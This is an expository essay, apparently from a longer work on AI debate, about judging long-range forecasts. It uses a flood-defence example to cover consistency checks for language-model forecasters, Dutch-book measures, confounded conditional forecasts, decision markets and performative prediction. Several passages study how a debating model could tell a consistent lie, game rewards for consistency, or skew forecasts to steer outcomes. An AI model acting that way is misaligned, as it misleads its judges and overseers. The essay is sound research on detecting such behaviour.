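If early signs reveal little about a particular long-run forecast, a judge might still trust forecasters who have been right about the distant future before, but hardly anyone has such a record. Forecasting tournaments were not designed to produce one, as Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert*, which defends the research that identified superforecasters. The organisers wanted rapid feedback, so they chose questions that would resolve soon. They also chose events that experts thought had a 10 to 90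 per cent chance of happening, since questions that are too easy or too hard cannot separate good forecasters from poor ones.

The flood question cannot meet both conditions at once. The chance of a flood behind the wetlands over thirty years is 35 per cent, well within the range, but the question takes thirty years to resolve. A one-year question resolves quickly, but the chance is 1.4 per cent. Tetlock and colleagues see sound statistical reasons to expect that methods for improving forecasts will help less as events become rarer, and they say nobody knows at what point they stop helping. They also present the argument of critics of their research that it might take centuries to discover who is well calibrated about rare events, and that even then we would have only one run of history to judge from. Defenders reply that deciding which risks deserve attention already depends on unstated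 probabilities, so trying to improve them is worthwhile.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say that good proxies for long-run outcomes are elusive and that progress may extend only one to five years ahead. They think even that could save many lives, and cities make some decisions on that timescale, such as when to repair a sea wall. Most of the questions in the institute's collaboration on AI risk will resolve in 2030, which will show whether the sceptics or the concerned group better understood the near future. The institute leaves open how much more weight the winners' forecasts for 2100 should then get.

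## Testing forecasts for consistency with one another

Most of the stand-ins so far depend on a later event, even if it is only a measurement of a wetland's width in 2031. But the judge can catch a contradiction between two forecasts on the day of the debate.

Suppose Bob argues against the wall by giving three probabilities. He says that the wall has a 0.1 chance of failing within thirty years, that a failure would have a 0.5 chance of being followed by a billion-dollar flood, and that the chance of both a failure and a flood is 0.2. The last number should be the product of the first two, which is 0.05. The judge can therefore tell that at least one of Bob's numbers is wrong without knowing anything about walls or waiting thirty years.

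A contradiction can therefore serve as a leaf claim. Alice only has to point out that Bob said 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, which the judge can confirm from the record of the debate without knowing how often walls fail.

This works only if Bob has to stand by what he said. Kovařík and Carey call such obligations commitments. In the debates they describe, the exchange continues until a debater makes a claim that contradicts their own answer or earlier commitments, or that is specific enough for the judge to verify. The judge can't verify a forecast for 2056, so such a forecast can end the debate only by contradicting the debater's answer or commitments. Kovařík and Carey expect consistency to favour whoever describes the world truthfully, and they think commitments are critical to the success of debate. They add that a debate would need rules for how each new argument changes a debater's commitments.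 If Bob could simply replace his 0.2 with 0.05 once Alice had caught him, he would risk nothing by trying the higher number.

### Ten checks

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a test for AI systems. They ask a model about several related events, each in a separate query, and apply ten checks to see whether the answers are consistent. In the table, P(X) is the probability the forecaster gives to event X.

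| Check | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(X) + P(not X) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(X) = P(Y), if X and Y mean the same |
| Consequence | P(X) ≤ P(Y), if X implies Y |
| And | P(X and Y) is at most the smaller of P(X) and P(Y), and at least P(X) + P(Y) − 1 |
| Or | P(X or Y) is at least the larger of P(X) and P(Y), and at most P(X) + P(Y) |
| And–or | P(X) + P(Y) = P(X or Y) + P(X and Y) |
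| But | P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y and not X) |
| Conditional | P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(X and Y) |
| Double conditional | P(X) × P(Y given X) × P(Z given X and Y) = P(X and Y and Z) |
| Expected evidence | P(X) = P(X given Y) × P(Y) + P(X given not Y) × (1 − P(Y)) |

Bob failed the conditional check. The debaters' forecasts about the shrinking wetland belt passed the check on expected evidence, since Alice's forecast of 0.35 was the average of her 0.42 and 0.28, weighted by the chance of each.

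Language models wrote the combined questions. Paleka and colleagues had a model rate how relevant the paired events were to each other, to avoid questions such as what SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40 per cent. They used another model query to discard sets of questions whose wording broke the intended logic, for example when a supposed negation wasn't quite the opposite of the original.

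### The profit a bettor could guarantee

A judge also needs to know how bad a contradiction is. A model that gives 48 per cent on one run and 50 per cent on the next is only slightly inconsistent, and a pass-or-fail rule would reject every forecaster. Paleka and colleagues measure a contradiction by the profit someone could make from it. If a bookmaker's odds contradict one another, a bettor can place a combination of bets, known as a Dutch book, that makes money whatever happens.

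The bettor could raise the stakes forever against a bookmaker who never changed the odds, so Paleka and colleagues imagine that the forecaster runs a market whose prices move as the bettor trades. A bettor who moves the price of an event from *x* to *y* earns ln y − ln x if the event happens, and ln(1 − y) − ln(1 − x) if it doesn't. In each case, the amount is the improvement in the logarithmic score. The arbitrage measure, V, is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee whatever the outcome.

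For the conditional check, let *a* be Bob's probability that the wall fails, *b* his probability of a flood given a failure, and *c* his probability of both. The bettor moves these prices to *p*, *q* and *pq*, which are consistent. There are three possible outcomes, because the bet on a flood given a failure is called off if the wall stands. The bettor earns

- ln(p/a) + ln(q/b) + ln(pq/c) if the wall fails and a flood follows,
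- ln(p/a) + ln((1 − q)/(1 − b)) + ln((1 − pq)/(1 − c)) if it fails and no flood follows,
- ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) + ln((1 − pq)/(1 − c)) if it stands.

The guaranteed profit is largest when all three are equal. Setting them equal gives two equations:

(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) = (1 − a) / (a(1 − b)), and

(1 − q)(1 − pq) / (q · pq) = (1 − b)(1 − c) / (bc).

Solving these for *p* and *q* and putting the result back into any of the three profits gives

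V = −2 ln( √(abc) + √((1 − ab)(1 − c)) ).

If Bob is consistent, c = ab, so the expression in brackets is ab + (1 − ab) = 1 and V is zero. With his actual numbers, the bettor moves the prices to about 0.15, 0.69 and 0.10 and earns 0.057 in every outcome. The formula depends only on the product *ab* and on *c*, so Bob loses as much as he would by giving probabilities of 0.05 and 0.2 to two wordings of the same question.

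Paleka and colleagues count a contradiction as a violation if V is at least 0.01, which is about the profit that can be made from a forecaster who gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite. Bob's V is nearly six times that threshold. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. If a forecaster gives 0.89 to an event and 0.01 to its opposite, the total is also 0.1 away from 1, but V is 0.057. This makes the measure suitable for forecasts of rare disasters, where the difference between 1 and 11 per cent matters more than the difference between 50 and 60 per cent.

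They also use a statistical measure that compares the forecaster with someone who estimates each probability by running an accurate simulator 400 times. These estimates would be somewhat noisy, so the test allows forecasts to be inconsistent by up to 2.58 standard deviations. Bob's are inconsistent by about seven.

### Whether consistent forecasters forecast better

The measures would be much more useful if consistent forecasters were also more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this on models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama 3.1. They used 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles, all resolved between May and August 2024. They measured the correlation between forecasters' contradictions and their Brier scores. Lower is better for both, so a correlation near 1 means that more consistent forecasters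 were also more accurate.

| Check (arbitrage measure) | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks did best, perhaps because a model can learn the habit of making the probabilities of two opposites add up to 1, but passing a conditional check requires some grasp of how events depend on one another. The 0.92 is the highest of ten figures, so chance probably raised it a little. Both columns come from the same forecasters, which are at most fifteen set-ups of a few underlying models, so they are not independent results.

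Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that some of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, the models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores on the two sets of questions. The ten checks combined were only slightly better than the exam at identifying good forecasters, while the conditional check was much better.

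Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They showed each model sixty days of a stock's returns and asked for the chance that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. They combined four ranges into fourteen events and asked about each event in a separate query. A computer then searched for the best Dutch book, the set of bets against all fourteen answers with the largest guaranteed profit. That profit per unit staked ran from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ran only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two measures ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some models may have known the outcomes from their training data, which would have improved their Brier scores, and the test covered only stock returns.

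In both studies the forecasts resolved within a day or a few months, and nobody knows whether the correlation holds over decades. Paleka and colleagues built a benchmark that will provide some evidence. It has 900 questions that resolve by 2028 and 3,000 sets of related questions made from them. One set asks whether the United States will pass a law on the ethical use of AI in energy management, whether Canada will adopt a national AI policy, and whether both will happen. A trainer can score a model's consistency on these questions today. Once they resolve, she can check whether the models that contradicted themselves least were also the most accurate over several years.

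Andrews and Sarkar also tested longer horizons, asking GPT-OSS-120B about a stock's return on a single day two, five and ten years away. The guaranteed profit was 0.0080 at two years, 0.0070 at five and 0.0077 at ten. So the test is as easy to run ten years ahead as two, but the score doesn't show whether the model's forecasts for a day in 2035 are any good.

### Consistent and wrong

Consistent forecasts can be less accurate than inconsistent ones. If the true chance of a flood behind the wall is 0.20, a forecaster who gives a flood a probability of 0.9 and no flood 0.1 is consistent, but her expected Brier score is 0.65, much worse than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 0.5. A forecaster who gives a flood 0.30 and no flood 0.85 fails the negation check because the two probabilities add up to more than 1, but his expected score is about 0.17 on each question.

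*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) builds on Bruno de Finetti's proof that a set of probabilities is safe from every Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution fits all of them. If Bob's numbers survive the full search for a Dutch book, the judge can therefore learn nothing more by testing the same numbers for consistency. Andrews stresses that a coherent set of beliefs could still be terrible. In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent is coherent.

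Alice's forecasts about the wetlands are consistent with one another, and so are Bob's, although Alice and Bob disagree about the chance of a flood. The judge can check both sets for consistency and will find no contradiction within either.

Consistency checks make it harder for Bob to lie about one forecast without changing others. Suppose he privately agrees with all of Alice's numbers but wants to claim an overall flood probability of 0.20. The trainer will score the forecast of the belt's erosion in 2031, so he reports an honest 0.5. The check on expected evidence then requires his two later flood forecasts to average 0.20, so he says 0.25 and 0.15 instead of 0.42 and 0.28. His forecasts are now consistent, and nobody can score the false ones until 2056. Consistency would make him as honest about the flood as he is about the erosion only if something else fixed the two later forecasts,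 which connect the questions.

A false story about 2056 can stay consistent without ever leading to anything the judge can check, whereas a lie in the photograph game could lead to a pixel that the judge could check.

Bob can also become consistent by seeing all the questions at once. When Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B all fourteen events in a single query, the contradictions almost disappeared, and those that remained were about as large as rounding would produce. In an ordinary debate, Bob can read everything he has already said and do the arithmetic before he speaks. For the checks to find anything, a trainer would have to question separate copies of Bob that can't see one another's answers. If the copies have been through the same training, though, they may all have learned the same false story.

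Separate questioning also risks punishing an honest debater. Andrews and Sarkar added remarks to the question that should have made no difference, and some increased contradictions up to tenfold. One of the worst came from someone who admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70 per cent. Even a mention that the asker's phone battery was at 70 per cent had a measurable effect. An opponent who could show such remarks to some copies of an honest debater and not others could make it seem to contradict itself.

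### Repairing forecasts and training for consistency

If a model's forecasts contradict each other, a trainer can correct them afterwards or reward the model for consistency in training. The arbitrage measure provides a correction, because the bettor's prices are consistent and score better than the forecaster's in every outcome. In Bob's case the gain is 0.057 for the three forecasts together, but single forecasts can get worse. Suppose the wall has a 0.1 chance of failing and a flood would follow with probability 0.5, so that Bob lied only about the combined chance. The correction changes his two true forecasts to 0.15 and 0.69 and gives a combined chance of 0.10, twice the true value. A judge who settled contradictions this way would reward Bob for the lie, so in a debate it is better to make him lose the point.

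In an election example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1 per cent and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5 per cent. These cannot both be right. The smallest change that removes the contradiction sets both to 0.45. If the true chances are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it wrong.

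Yuan and colleagues then compared ways of reconciling forecasts on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. GPT-5.1 made the original forecasts using web search, for these questions and for related ones written by another model. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, to read each group of forecasts together with the reasoning behind them and produce new ones. Its training score gave about equal weight to the Brier score on resolved questions, a penalty for contradictions, and a penalty for straying from the original forecasts. They removed parts one at a time to find out which mattered.

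| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions among outcomes that should add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| Asking GPT-5.1 to make them consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model, no penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained model, without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |

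The methods that removed every contradiction did little for accuracy or made it worse. The trained model was just as accurate without the penalty for contradictions; the gap between 9.3 and 9.7 per cent is well within chance. It became more accurate by learning from outcomes and reading the reasoning. A trainer working on forecasts for 2056 can use the reasoning and the penalty, but has no outcomes to train on.

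Paleka and colleagues had a similar result with GPT-4o-mini. Their forecaster queries the model on related questions, applies the bettor's corrections and reports the corrected number. They repeated this process up to four times. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks they corrected for, but it did not reliably improve on the other checks or in accuracy.

These results also cast doubt on using consistency as a sign of accuracy once a trainer rewards it. Nobody had trained the models in the correlation studies to pass these checks. A model that answers separate questions consistently without such training probably bases its answers on a single understanding of the world, and a good understanding also helps it forecast. If the trainer rewards consistency itself, the model can achieve it in easier ways. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model could pass the negation, paraphrase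 and expected-evidence checks by answering 0.5 to everything. A debater could start from the number most likely to win over the judge and work backwards to other forecasts that fit it. The strong correlation would then disappear, because consistency would no longer depend on understanding the world well. In OpenForesight, Chandak and colleagues rewarded correct forecasts, and the model's forecasts came to contradict one another less as a result.

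Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing the checks at random, or training an adversary to invent checks that the forecaster is likely to fail. In a debate, the opponent can be that adversary. An opponent who is good at finding contradictions would make it much harder to get by with answering 0.5 to everything, because a debater has to defend an answer. But the better the opponent is at finding contradictions, the more completely training will remove them from Bob's story, and de Finetti's theorem does not rule out that the story is false.

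### Contradictions spread over many questions

Training for consistency has had some success on easier problems. UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, part of its research agenda, describes a 2025 study in which Wen and colleagues trained a model without human labels. They instead used labels chosen so that each could be predicted from the others and as few as possible contradicted one another. The model did nearly as well as one trained on labelled data. UK AISI hopes such methods could supervise tasks where feedback comes too late, such as advice on designing an experiment.

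UK AISI also asks whether the method could correct a model that starts out misaligned. If most of a model's answers are roughly right, making them agree will tend to correct the ones that aren't. But if the model leans towards the wetlands in nearly everything it says about the coast, making its answers agree could remove the few honest ones. Someone would notice this if the questions had known answers. In the same agenda, UK AISI warns that some methods of this kind could themselves cause misalignment, and says researchers would want to know in advance which ones.

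Another open question is whether a model whose forecasts are consistent within every group of questions of some fixed size will in practice be consistent overall. According to UK AISI, the existing results come from short problems where each question has obvious variants, such as the same statement reversed. In general, the model would have to work out for itself which questions are related.

A set of forecasts can be inconsistent even if every pair in it is consistent. Suppose Bob divides a thirty-year period into three decades and gives a 0.4 chance that the first disastrous flood comes in each one. Any two of these probabilities add up to 0.8, which is possible, so a check on pairs finds no inconsistency. All three add up to 1.2, which is more than 1 and therefore impossible. Checks on larger groups can fail in the same way. If Bob names eleven outcomes, only one of which can happen, and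 gives each a probability of 0.1, any ten of them pass but all eleven together fail.

Checking all the forecasts together soon becomes impractical, because the method that Andrews and Sarkar use has to consider every combination of outcomes. Four possible returns on each of four days make 256 combinations, but a yes-or-no question about each of thirty years makes about a billion. In a debate, the opponent searches for the contradiction, and the judge only has to add up the three decades once Alice has pointed them out. If Bob's case rests on hundreds of forecasts, though, a contradiction among them can be as hard for Alice to find as the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

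## Conditional forecasts and the option that was not taken

Bob can mislead the mayor without contradicting himself or stating a wrong probability, by answering a slightly different question from hers. She wants to know how likely a flood is if she restores the wetlands, but Bob tells her how often floods strike cities that restore theirs. The two numbers can be far apart, because a city's reasons for choosing a defence can also affect its flood risk.

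### Seeing a wall and building one

Suppose the city's engineers are still studying whether its coast is high-risk or low-risk, and the debaters think the two results equally likely. The wall is the better defence either way, but it costs more, so the city will probably build it only if the risk turns out to be high.

| Result of the study | Chance of a flood behind the wall | Chance of a flood behind the wetlands | Chance that the city builds the wall |
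|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 0.3 | 0.5 | 90% |
| Low risk | 0.1 | 0.2 | 20% |

Before the study is finished, the average chance of flooding is 0.20 with the wall and 0.35 with the wetlands, the figures the debaters have been arguing about. Suppose 200 cities are in this position and 100 of them have high risk.

- The wall goes up in 90 high-risk cities, where 27 floods follow, and in 20 low-risk cities, where 2 follow. That makes 29 floods in 110 cities, or 0.264.
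- The wetlands go to 10 high-risk cities, where 5 floods follow, and to 80 low-risk cities, where 16 follow. That makes 21 floods in 90 cities, or 0.233.

Cities with wetlands flood less often, although on any given coast the wall would have been safer.

The figure of 0.264 is a conditional forecast, the probability of a flood given that we see the city build a wall. Statisticians write it P(F | wall). The mayor needs the probability of a flood if she imposes the wall whatever the engineers find, which they write P(F | do(wall)). Both are averages of the same two numbers, 0.3 and 0.1, with different weights:

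P(F | do(wall)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20,

P(F | wall) = 0.82 × 0.3 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.264.

The weight of 0.82 is the share of high-risk cities among those that build walls. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives a medical example of the same gap in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56 per cent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D might lower the risk a little.

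Proper scoring makes this worse, since it rewards accuracy about what happens. Over many such cities, a forecaster gets the best Brier score by answering 0.264 and 0.233. The mayor's numbers, 0.20 and 0.35, would score worse on both questions. The consistency checks don't help either, because the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the 55 per cent of cities that build walls and the 45 per cent that don't, average 0.25, the overall flood rate. Training a model on thousands of resolved conditional questions will therefore make it better at giving an answer that favours the wrong plan.

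In the debate, Bob can cite the records of the 200 cities, and the judge can count the floods and confirm that he is right. Alice replies that cities build walls where the danger is greatest. If the records list each coast's risk, she wins, because the judge can compare cities with similar risk and see that the wall does better in both groups. If the engineers' findings never reached the records, Alice's explanation is still plausible, but only Bob has figures to support his case, and the judge has to guess how much of the difference comes from the choice of coast.

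### Changing the question

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the same trap in pandemic policy. An adviser might ask forecasters how many people will die of COVID-19 if a government mandates face masks and how many if it doesn't, then treat the difference as the effect of the mandate. But governments are more likely to mandate masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster convinced that masks save lives could honestly predict more deaths with the mandate than without it. The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15* identifies this as the endogeneity problem that economists know from studying the past, applied to the future.

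Karger and colleagues propose asking instead for the number of deaths without the policy and the number if the government implements it immediately, holding all else equal in the immediate short run. Forecasters then don't have to think about the circumstances in which a mandate would pass. The word "immediately" matters because if someone asks in March 2020 about a mandate that begins in March 2021, forecasters first have to guess how the pandemic will look a year later.

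For the flood debate, the reworded question would be how likely a flood is if the city starts on the wall tomorrow, before the engineers report. The right answer is 0.20, but the right baseline is less obvious. With no instruction to the city, the flood chance is 0.25, because the city might build either defence. Ordering the wall lowers the chance by only 5 points from that baseline, and by 15 points compared with ordering the city to restore the wetlands. Karger and colleagues note that their baseline can include some chance that the government adopts the policy later anyway, and that a third question, about what happens if the government does not implement the policy immediately, would separate the two comparisons.

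"All else equal" also applies only at the moment of the decision. If people build thousands of houses behind a flood wall because they feel safe there, the extra damage in a later flood is an effect of the wall, and the forecast should include it.

The new wording gives the mayor the number she needs, but the trainer has no suitable outcome to score it against. If the city waits for its engineers' study and then builds the wall, it joins the cities that chose a wall after a study, which flood 26.4 per cent of the time. Scoring an answer of 0.20 against their outcomes would penalise a correct answer to the new question. Karger and colleagues therefore scored forecasts about COVID-19 policies by comparing them with other forecasters' answers.

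### Markets that advise a decision

In *Policy Markets* (1996), the economist Robin Hanson sketched how traders could supply conditional forecasts, such as the chance of war if Bill Clinton won re-election. In the flood example above, one asset would pay a dollar if the city builds the wall and a flood follows, and another would pay a dollar if the city builds the wall, whether or not a flood follows. The price of the first divided by the price of the second is the market's estimate of the chance of a flood given the wall. Well-informed traders would pay 14.5 cents for the first and 55 cents for the second, so the estimate is 0.264, which is the misleading number even though the market works perfectly. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, an early essay on the problem, works through a case in which a society governed by such prices makes the wrong decision.

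Hanson calls government by these prices futarchy. Dynomight argues that the problem remains even if the city promises to follow the market, although the engineers' private findings could then no longer sway the choice. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, and traders think there is a 59 per cent chance that it always lands heads, so coin A is the better choice by one point. Only the coin with the higher price at the close is flipped. Its contracts pay a dollar for heads, and buyers of the other coin's contracts get their money back. Someone buying coin B's contracts expects other traders to find out which kind of coin it is. If it always lands heads, its price rises, it is flipped and she wins. If it always lands tails, its price falls and she gets a refund. She will therefore pay far more than 59 cents.

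Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, turned this into a real market and revealed what coin B was a day before the close. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes the test. Traders bid coin B well above coin A, as Dynomight had predicted, but the prices reflected the truth by the close.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts the result but not the conclusion. He says the bias arises only when new information arrives after the price is set and the decision depends on that information. If nothing relevant can arrive between the price and the decision, the bias goes away. He suggests letting people with access to the decision maker's information trade, and having the organisers announce the timing of a decision just before making it.

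Dynomight designed a harder case to show that the bias can last until the close. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals what coin B is. So the close is as likely to come before the revelation as after it. If coin B is trading higher and the market closes early, the buyer holds a 59 per cent chance of a dollar. If the revelation comes first, she wins a dollar 59 per cent of the time and otherwise gets a refund. She breaks even at a price *U* where

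0.5 × (0.59 − U) + 0.5 × 0.59 × (1 − U) = 0,

which gives about 74 cents. By the same sum, a coin B with only a 45 per cent chance of being the heads coin would sell for 62 cents, beat coin A and get the flip, although coin A is better by 15 points. One commenter on Dynomight's essay argued that overbidding stops paying once the bids themselves cause the choice. This case shows that the protection is incomplete, since the buyer can still hope for a revelation before the close.

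Hanson proposes splitting the choice, so that just before each moment when the market might close, traders price three options: coin A, coin B, and waiting. His argument is the stronger one on the narrow point, because every example of the bias contains the sequence he describes. Whether anyone can prevent that sequence depends on the decision. The gap before the decision is very short if a judge rules as soon as the arguments end and the city has bound itself to her ruling, but it is long if a mayor hears the verdict and then consults her engineers. A promise to follow the verdict also doesn't remove the bias from the records of other cities, which made no such promise.

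### Only the chosen plan gets a score

Even with that gap closed, the payments can reward a dishonest forecast. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a project manager who will hire one of two developers and runs a market on whether each would finish on time. The markets stand at 60 per cent for developer A and 80 per cent for developer B. An expert believes the right figures are 70 and 80. She is paid for improving a forecast, but only the forecast about the developer who is hired is scored. If she is honest, the manager hires B and she earns nothing, because she agrees with the market's forecast for B. If she pretends that B is incompetent and pushes B's forecast below 70 per cent, the manager hires A and she is paid for raising A's forecast to 70.

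A debater who knows more about one plan than the other has the same temptation. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that if the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy for every expert in such a market. Chen and colleagues extend this result, proving that honest incentives are possible if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen, a condition they call full support.

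Suppose the city is certain to build the wall, and two forecasters agree about the wall but disagree about the wetlands. Their pay depends on the forecast, the chosen plan and the outcome of that plan. A given forecast therefore has the same expected pay for both of them, so no payment formula can make each of them strictly prefer to report her own belief about the wetlands. Dynomight proves a similar theorem for markets that cancel their bets when the price is too low.

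Full support alone isn't enough, because a forecast about a plan that the city rarely chooses would rarely be scored. Chen and colleagues fix this by dividing each score by the chance that the city had of choosing that plan. Suppose the city builds the wall with chance *d* and restores the wetlands with chance 1 − d, and let L<sub>wall</sub> and L<sub>wet</sub> be a forecaster's expected Brier losses for the two plans. Her expected total is

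d × (L<sub>wall</sub> / d) + (1 − d) × (L<sub>wet</sub> / (1 − d)) = L<sub>wall</sub> + L<sub>wet</sub>.

The chances cancel, so she gains nothing on average by pushing the city towards one plan and does best by reporting both beliefs truthfully.

The same division corrects the comparison between the 200 cities. High-risk cities had a 0.9 chance of building the wall and low-risk ones a 0.2 chance, so the judge estimates the wall's floods as 27/0.9 + 2/0.2 = 40 out of 200, or 0.20. For the wetlands she gets 5/0.1 + 16/0.8 = 70 out of 200, or 0.35. Both match the figures the mayor needs. But the judge has to know how likely each city was to choose as it did, and for that she needs the engineers' findings, unless the city decided by a published lottery that states the chances.

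### The price of a 5 per cent chance

Suppose the mayor agrees to draw lots, following the verdict 95 per cent of the time and doing the opposite 5 per cent of the time. If the verdict is for the wall, the draw raises the city's flood chance from 0.20 to 0.2075. A flood costs more than 1 billion dollars, so the draw costs the city more than 7.5 million dollars on average. In return, Bob's forecast about the wetlands can be scored. If he reports 0.20 when he believes 0.35, he expects an extra loss of 0.0225 whatever the odds of the draw, because a loss that is counted one time in twenty is multiplied by twenty.

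The mayor could cut the chance to 1 per cent and the cost to 1.5 million dollars, but the multiplier would rise to 100. Chen and colleagues prove that the decision maker's worst-case payment grows without limit as the smallest chance approaches zero. They also show that the smallest chance a budget allows is the largest unadjusted payment a plan could require, divided by the budget. If that payment is 1 dollar and the budget is 20 dollars, every plan needs at least a 5 per cent chance. The best plan can then go ahead 95 per cent of the time if there are two plans, but only 55 per cent of the time if there are ten, because the other nine take up 45 per cent.

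Large multipliers also make the scores noisy. When the trainer scores every question, about 160 resolved questions can separate a forecast of 0.35 from one of 0.20. If she scores the wetlands only one time in twenty and multiplies by twenty, the same comparison takes about 3,300 decisions, each with its own thirty-year wait.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) makes one part of this easier, because forecasters don't have to know the rule for choosing as long as they trust that it gives every option a chance. But that trust is hard to earn. Chen and colleagues doubt that the project manager in their own example would knowingly hire the slower developer, and they think a more credible mechanism will probably have to come first. A mayor would find it even harder to tell residents that she drew lots and built the defence she believed to be worse.

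Hanson proposes a less harmful lottery in *Decision Selection Bias*. Failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one, so a government could randomly reject about 5 per cent of the proposals it would otherwise adopt. Forecasts of what happens without a proposal would then be reliable, but forecasts of what happens with it could still be biased. The lottery suits a choice between acting and waiting better than a choice between two large building projects.

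The mayor can get honest advice without a lottery if she asks only for a recommendation. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, studies both recommendations and predictions. Suppose the mayor asks one adviser to name a plan and pays a dollar if the city stays dry. The adviser expects 80 cents for naming the wall and 65 for naming the wetlands, so it names the wall. The mayor can trust that the recommendation is sincere, but she learns nothing reliable about the rejected plan.

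This payment doesn't fit a debate, which is zero-sum. If Alice earns a dollar when her wall keeps the city dry, Bob has to lose a dollar, so he would gain from a flood. Debaters also have a stake in the decision itself. In their work on decision markets, Chen and colleagues assume that experts don't care which option wins, apart from the scores. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with experts who do care, and describes them as common in practice. Bob is such an expert, because training rewards him when the judge picks the wetlands. The trainer could reward him equally for winning and losing. His forecast would then be honest, but this would remove the contest that was supposed to make him look for Alice's mistakes.

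### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also influence its own outcome. If the judge announces a high chance of flooding behind the wetlands, the city may spend more on repairing them, which would lower that chance. Computer scientists call this performative prediction, a term Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020.

Suppose that announcing a probability *q* makes the true chance 0.35 − 0.4*q*. A forecast of 0.35 is wrong because it leads to repairs that lower the chance to 0.21. If the judge announces 0.21 instead, the city makes fewer repairs and the chance rises to 0.27. Further corrections settle at 0.25, the only forecast that matches the true chance once she announces it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated corrections settle like this when the forecast has a weak enough effect on the outcome.

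A forecaster who wants the best Brier score won't announce 0.25, though. Her expected loss is still (p − q)² + p(1 − p), where *p* is the true chance and *q* is her forecast, but her forecast now affects *p* too. The loss is smallest when she announces about 0.31, which leads the city to make enough repairs to lower the chance to 0.23. The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecast can't affect the event.

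Exaggeration helps the city in this case, but it does not always help. Suppose a frightening forecast drives away insurers and residents, the city stops repairing the belt, and the true chance of a flood becomes 0.1 + 0.8q. A forecast of 0.5 then matches the true chance and has an expected loss of 0.25. If the forecaster announces that a flood is certain, its chance rises to 0.9 and her expected loss falls to 0.1. She would do equally well by announcing that a flood is impossible, which would lower its chance to 0.1. The score gives her an incentive to make the outcome more predictable, whether that makes a flood more likely or less likely.

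Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to remove this incentive from an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. A random draw sometimes hides the answer from everyone, and the trainer scores the oracle only in those cases. People read the answer the rest of the time. Because the oracle earns reward only when nobody has read its answer, it has nothing to gain from influencing readers.

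But an oracle trained on hidden answers predicts what happens when nobody has read its forecast. Without advice, the city follows its old habits and builds walls mostly where the risk is high, so the oracle learns to answer 0.264 for cities that build walls and 0.233 for the wetlands. To get the mayor's numbers, the trainer would have to choose the plan at random as well as hide the answer. In a debate she would also have to hide the arguments, since Bob's speech can change how the city behaves as easily as his number can. She would have to wait thirty years to score any of the hidden answers.

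### Whether there is a fact to find

So far we have assumed that the rejected plan has a flood probability that someone could in principle estimate correctly. If the city builds the wall and stays dry for thirty years, Bob might still say that the city would have stayed dry with the wetlands too. Philosophers disagree about whether such a statement can be true.

In David Lewis's account from the 1970s, "if the city had restored the wetlands, it would have flooded" is true when some world with restored wetlands and a flood is more like ours than any world with restored wetlands and no flood. If the flood is a matter of chance, worlds of both kinds seem equally close, since they differ only in how a chance event turned out. "It would have flooded" and "it would not have flooded" are then both false. Robert Stalnaker thought that one of the two must always be true, though there may be no fact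 about which. Alan Hájek argues that most counterfactuals people assert are false. He thinks even "if I had let go of the glass, it would have fallen" is false, because physics leaves a minute chance that it would not have.

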